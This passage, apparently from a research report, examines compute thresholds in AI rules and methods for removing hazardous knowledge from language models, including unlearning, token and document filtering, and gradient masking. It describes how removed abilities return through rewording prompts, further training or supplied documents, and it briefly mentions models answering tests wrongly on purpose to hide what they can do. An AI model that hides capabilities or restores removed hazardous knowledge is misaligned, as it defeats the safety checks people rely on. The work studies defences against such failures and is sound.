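Some rules use training compute as a substitute for general capability. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and includes later fine-tuning. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy required new tests after six months of further fine-tuning, or when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last one tested. Effective compute also accounts for better algorithms.

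Compute has a practical advantage over any test score because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. Ren and colleagues found that, for the models of 2024, compute also predicted their ranking on hazardous knowledge about as well as the general score did.

It works less well across families. Suppose capability rises by 1 for every tenfold increase in compute in each of two families, but the first family's developer has better data and algorithms.

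| Training compute | First family | Second family |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 0 |
| 10²⁵ | 2 | 1 |
| 10²⁶ | 3 | 2 |

With a threshold of 10²⁵, the first developer can reach a capability of almost 2 without crossing it, while the second crosses it at 1. As algorithms improve, more developers resemble the first one, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. In Pimpale and colleagues' comparison, predictions from compute had 1.5 times the error of predictions from the general component.

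Compute thresholds also miss capability gained through post-training or longer runs. A limit on pretraining compute would not distinguish GLM-5.2 from GLM-5.3, although their hacking abilities differ. Even a limit that included post-training would not account for whether a model uses two million or ten million tokens when it is run. Compute thresholds are therefore reasonable for deciding which large models to test, but a model below the threshold is not necessarily safe.

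### What an internal factor would add

Even if researchers found and could measure an internal general factor, forecasts would not automatically become more precise, because a loading of 0.9 would still leave the same wide range of possible hacking skill. To narrow that range, researchers would also have to measure the skills specific to hacking.

If hacking ability depended on a known internal property, forecasts could remain valid when developers changed how they build models, because researchers could check whether a new training method strengthened that property or improved hacking in some other way. They could also measure the property partway through training, before anyone had built a good scaffold for the model, and deliberately wrong answers on a test would not be enough to hide it.

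Without such a measurement, a forecaster has to re-estimate the loading for each generation of models. General capability can indicate when a dangerous ability is close enough to be worth testing for, but determining whether a model has it requires direct tests with good tools and plenty of running time.

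## Removing one capability while keeping the rest

If tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, its developer might try to remove it while keeping the others. How well this works depends on whether that ability shares parts with the others, so attempts at removal also provide evidence about how the model's abilities are organized internally.

### Measuring success

A developer who tries to remove one capability from a model has to measure how much of it is gone, whether it stays gone, and how much of the model's other abilities remain.

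The target score should fall to what an ignorant model would get, which can be higher than the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions in WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge test that Ren and colleagues compared with general capability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues therefore left out the questions that three other models could guess from the options alone.

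Subjects closely related to the removed one are the strictest test of whether a model has kept its other abilities. Removing knowledge of biological weapons is more likely to damage the model's knowledge of virology than of history, and an average score over dozens of subjects can hide that damage.

A removed ability may return when people reword the question, train the model further or give it documents to read. *Position* (2026), an essay on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", adds that training on a set of texts can give a model general skills that apply beyond those texts. The model may keep these skills even after it stops answering questions about the texts.

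### The removal calculation

Thomson's sampling theory predicts that removing one capability from a model will damage the others. Suppose a model has 10,000 elements and eleven tasks, and each task uses a random half of the elements. Deleting all 5,000 elements used by one task removes that capability completely, but each of the other ten tasks also loses about half of its elements.

The developer could instead delete only the elements that no other task uses. Each of the ten other tasks has a 1/2 chance of using any given element of the target, so the chance that none of them uses it is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. That is about five of the target's 5,000 elements, and deleting so few would hardly affect the target. A compromise is to delete the target's elements that at most four of the other tasks use.

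| What the developer deletes | Share of its elements the target loses | Share each other task loses |
|---|---|---|
| All the target's elements | 100% | 50% |
| Those that at most four other tasks use | 38% | 13% |
| Those that no other task uses | 0.1% | 0% |
| All the target's elements, in a model with separate modules | 100% | 0% |

Test scores could fall faster or more slowly than these shares, but the difference between the two cases is still large. With random sampling, any choice of elements that removes the target also does substantial damage to other capabilities, while in a modular model the target can be removed without affecting them.

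The case a real model resembles may depend on what the developer deletes. Li and Subramani found that tasks share most of their important attention heads and MLP blocks but few of their important neurons, so deleting whole heads or blocks should damage other tasks much more than deleting individual neurons.

### Unlearning after training

The most direct approach is to train a finished model until it loses the unwanted knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced both the WMDP test and a method of this kind, which they first called CUT (contrastive unlearn tuning). It works on the model's internal activity at one layer:

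1. The researchers give the original model a prompt that calls it a novice at a topic such as bioterrorism, and another that calls it an expert. Subtracting the expert activity from the novice activity gives a direction that represents not knowing the topic.
2. They train a copy of the model on hazardous text, so that its activity moves from the original's activity toward the novice direction.
3. They also train the copy on ordinary Wikipedia text, so that its activity there stays the same as the original's.

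Training minimizes a weighted sum of the errors in steps 2 and 3 and changes the weights of only three layers. The later and better-known form of the method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), pushes the activity in a random direction instead.

The table shows the results for CUT. MT-Bench rates the quality of a model's conversation.

| | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
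|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, after | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 7.20 |
| Yi-34B, before | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B, after | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% | 7.11 |

Zephyr's accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell nearly to the level of guessing, while its average on MMLU fell by only 1.5 points. But if MMLU's 57 subjects are weighted equally, drops of more than 40 points in just two of them could account for that change. Li and colleagues found large drops in virology and computer security, the two subjects closest to the targets, while scores in college biology and computer science held up.

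The researchers had also collected harmless biology and security texts for step 3, but CUT worked better with unrelated text because training on nearby subjects tended to restore the hazardous knowledge. CUT therefore had little data for distinguishing hazardous virology from ordinary virology.

Further training can often restore an ability that a developer has suppressed, and sometimes rewording the prompt is enough. According to *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), emphasizing relevant keywords in a prompt recovers much of the supposedly unlearned knowledge, and methods that prevent this tend to damage the model's other abilities. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites evidence that substantial information may remain in the weights after unlearning.

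Given this fragility, the good MMLU scores may not show that hazardous knowledge is separate from the model's other capabilities. They would be evidence of that only if the method had removed the knowledge rather than made it hard to reach.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also keep a model from learning something in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter first searches for words from a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and passes documents that contain few or none, which make up more than 90% of the total. A small language model then checks the rest and rejects those that seem hazardous. The strictest version skipped the language model and rejected every document the search flagged, which removed 8% of the main training documents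 and 9% of those in a final training phase.

The filtered models scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer to a biology question separately. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated abilities. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text, about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. The unfiltered model got only about half of the WMDP biology questions right, so there was less knowledge to remove than there would be in a leading model.

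Filtering whole documents is crude, since a news report about a war may contain two sentences about a disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medicine and keep biology. To label medical tokens in a sample of text, they used a network that picks out interpretable features in a larger model. They then trained a small classifier on those labels and ran it over all the training data. In the most effective version, they replaced every medical token with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict the placeholder.

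The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It was slightly worse at biology and no worse at other subjects. It predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents instead produced a model that matched an ordinary one trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both kinds of filter became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

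These results count against the random version of sampling theory. A model trained without medical text still learns whatever medicine shares with other subjects. If medicine and ten other subjects each used a random half of the elements, the other ten would teach 99.9% of what medicine needs, so the filtered model should still do well on a medical exam. The filtered models scored around chance, which means the exams depend on much that only medical text teaches, probably mostly facts.

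The same results provide little evidence for or against a general factor. A model with excellent general reasoning still can't say what a drug treats if it has never read about the drug, just as an intelligent person couldn't.

### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

In ordinary training, any text can change any weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, limited which weights some of the text could change, so that they would know in advance which part of the model to delete. They set aside some neurons and trained the model on all the text, but in the affected layers, errors on certain words could change only those neurons. After training, they deleted the neurons.

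In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers chose 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", and set aside 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons was not selective on its own, since it raised the model's loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then repaired the model with a little training on ordinary text and tested whether two hazardous documents would restore the knowledge. Loss stayed 0.18 above its original level on hazardous text and 0.03 above on ordinary text, so most of the lasting damage was to the target.

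The lasting damage was almost as large (0.17) when they left the 20 words out of the measurement. They explain this with an effect they call absorption. Once the chosen neurons help predict the word "virus", they also help in other sentences about viruses. The model then makes smaller errors on those sentences, so training does less to build the same knowledge in other neurons. Absorption matters because nobody can label every hazardous text.

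Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and called it selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. Training treated three groups of articles differently:

- Biology articles could change only the reserved weights.
- For a random tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them.
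- The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The model then predicted biology text worse than a model trained without biology articles, and worse than one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles. This is possible because articles on other subjects contain some biology, which absorption drew into the reserved weights. The loss in general ability was equivalent to wasting about 5% of the training compute.

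They then trained each model on biology again and counted the steps until it matched an ordinary model.

| Method | Steps to recover biology | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The masked and filtered models needed more than 60% of that amount to recover, as expected if they had to learn most of the subject from scratch. The RMU model needed less than 10%, so it had probably kept most of its biology knowledge.

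In a separate experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on about one million tokens of it. Less knowledge of Spanish leaked into the rest of the model as they increased its size from 8 to 64 million parameters. But leading models are thousands of times larger, and the researchers measured only how well their models predict text, not whether they can perform tasks.

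Gradient masking shows that a network can keep its knowledge of biology separate from its other knowledge, with little downside, if training forces it to. Knowledge of biology therefore probably does not have to depend on the same weights as everything else. But this result does not show that ordinary training separates them, and the poor results of unlearning suggest that it often does not, or at least not in a way that current methods can find.

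### Skills and their prerequisites

Removal can also fail because a skill depends on others. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, asked whether a network can learn a narrow skill without learning broader ones first, and whether it stores skills in separable parts.

To answer the question about learning, the researchers used an artificial task in which a network sees a string of zeros and ones and has to say whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Four simple versions each used a separate set of four positions, and a composite version used all 16. When the researchers trained 40 networks on the simple and composite versions together, 27 learned the composite one. When they trained 40 networks on the composite version alone, none learned it, even after two billion examples.

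The likely reason is that a network can solve the four small problems first and then combine the answers. For example, if three of the four groups have an odd number of ones, the total is odd. A network that is never trained on the small problems has to learn the rule for all 16 positions at once.

This resembles mutualism, because learning some skills makes another learnable. A developer could also block a dangerous skill by filtering out its prerequisites, but the model would lose whatever else depends on them. Michaud and colleagues warn that the task is contrived. Many real skills do not need such breadth. For example, self-driving cars learn to drive without training on web text.

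To study how skills are stored, the researchers trained networks on two composite skills, then deleted the neurons that mattered least for the skill they wanted to keep, hoping to destroy the other. Often they could still recover part of the unwanted skill with a little training. How entangled the skills were varied with the random starting weights, and in some networks deletion separated the two cleanly. The researchers then trained an entangled network further on the wanted skill, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons toward zero, and could no longer recover the unwanted skill. The entanglement was an accident of training, since the network could perform one skill without any trace of the other.

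Michaud and colleagues also tried to shrink Llama-3.2-1B to a model that only predicts Python code. Deleting the neurons that seemed least important for Python worked no better than deleting random ones, once they had briefly retrained the model. This suggests that the model has no distinct set of Python neurons, or that their measure of importance missed it. Han and colleagues did find neurons that mattered much more for code, mathematics and logic than for other tasks, but they used short questions with exact answers. Predicting whole Python files also involves English comments, names and knowledge of the world, so it may use far more of the model. Michaud and colleagues did not measure what else the shrunken models could do, so their experiment doesn't show whether other skills were removed.

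They end by considering where a model's generality comes from, which is close to the question of a general factor. If it comes from many task-specific circuits, a developer should be able to copy the useful ones into a strong narrow model. If it comes from a single unified algorithm, a narrow model as strong as a general one may be hard to build.

### Facts, procedures and reasoning

Virology, medicine and biology are bodies of knowledge, and Spanish is a language with its own vocabulary. Facts are probably the easiest to remove, because few tasks need any particular fact. For example, hardly any task outside medicine depends on knowing the dose of a certain drug.

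Procedures are harder to remove, because the same one can serve many purposes. Fixing bugs and exploiting them take similar skills, so removing the ability to hack could ruin a programming assistant. Li and colleagues warn that removing security knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers. They did not try to remove knowledge of hazardous chemistry, because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

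General reasoning is the hardest capability to remove without harming others, since nearly every task needs it. Procedures should also be harder to remove than facts, but an edit by Merullo and colleagues only partly fits this order. It damaged factual recall and arithmetic but spared logic, and arithmetic, which is a procedure, was damaged more than many facts were. A procedure may be easy to remove if it relies on weights that little else uses.

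O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering biological knowledge out of the training data worked well, but filtering out toxic text has not reliably made models safer. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies, which don't depend on such knowledge. Reasoning should be at least as hard to filter out as toxicity, because a model can learn it from a legal judgment, a repair manual or a detective story. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a related limit of their method, which selects tokens by whether they are about medicine, not by whether they improve a model's medical ability.

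### Can a model rebuild what it has lost?

A model that reasons well might work out a fact it lacks. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology includes much of what someone would need to know to make a biological weapon. A filter narrow enough to leave biology intact might therefore leave the model enough to reconstruct the rest. For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, *REDaCT* (2026) counts removal as successful only if the removed information does not reappear in the reasoning, even indirectly.

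Removing the same facts could work in a weak model but fail in a stronger one, because small improvements in reasoning could make a model much more likely to infer everything that was removed. Suppose a dangerous procedure depends on ten missing facts, and a model can infer each one independently with a probability of 50%. It will get all ten about 0.1% of the time. At 90% per fact, it will get all ten about 35% of the time.

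Capable models may also be able to learn a skill from very little text. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. They found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but warn that this trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that the filter misses.

Giving a model the missing facts is easier still. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from biology paper abstracts. Their filtered models answered well when given the abstract, so the filter had removed the facts but left the ability to read and use them. Models with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text, could not use the abstracts. The two methods therefore fail in different ways. The researchers recommend combining them, but no combination they tried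 withstood both further training and supplied documents.

They also argue that a model that only reads out a document gives little extra help, because the user could have found and read it themselves. This is less reassuring if the model can turn documents into a workable plan. That ability may partly explain why people planned virology experiments better with Claude Mythos Preview than with only the internet. But Rathi and Radford note that a model that has to rebuild its knowledge must do so in long written reasoning, which gives monitoring systems more to catch.

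Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with at most 7 billion parameters, which reason far less well than the leading models of 2026. We can therefore infer little from it about how much of a removed capability a leading model could rebuild.

### Shared parts or a crude method?

When removing one capability damages others, either those abilities share parts with the target or the method was too imprecise. Researchers can test this by improving the method and seeing whether the damage shrinks.

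Removing one capability often damages others, partly because the removal method is imprecise. Rathi and Radford found that, for the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering out individual tokens damaged biology knowledge less than filtering out whole documents, so part of the damage from document filtering came from discarding harmless text. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU and similar methods for disturbing a model's activations without targeting the features that carry the unwanted knowledge, and proposes a more selective version.

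Damage to reasoning follows the same pattern. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested ways of removing information from models that process images as well as text. Every method that changed the weights also made the models worse at general reasoning, although none of them targeted it. The paper's explanation is that these methods unavoidably damage the computations behind reasoning. But its own method does less harm, changing the model's activity instead of its weights and leaving alone the directions of activity that matter most for reasoning. When those directions weren't protected, reasoning dropped noticeably, so at least some of the damage was avoidable.

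Removing one ability may necessarily harm others that are entangled with it, however good the methods become. Cloud and colleagues accept this possibility and claim only that their approach could make the trade-off more efficient. The slight loss in biology under token filtering could be an example, or it could come from the classifier's mistakes.

If removing one capability unavoidably damaged others, that would be evidence that they share parts, but not that the model has an internal general factor. Medicine and biology, for example, could share much that is of no use in law. If removal had weakened a general factor, the damage should have reached even distant subjects in proportion to their loadings on that factor, and none of these experiments tested this.

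In a more informative experiment, researchers would filter out the text that teaches one kind of reasoning, such as mathematical proof, and replace it with an equal amount of text that requires little reasoning. They could then test the model on legal arguments and planning, supplying all the necessary facts. If those scores fell along with the mathematics scores, the different kinds of reasoning would share something that the missing text had helped to build. If only the mathematics scores fell, a developer could hope to remove some kinds of reasoning as easily as facts.
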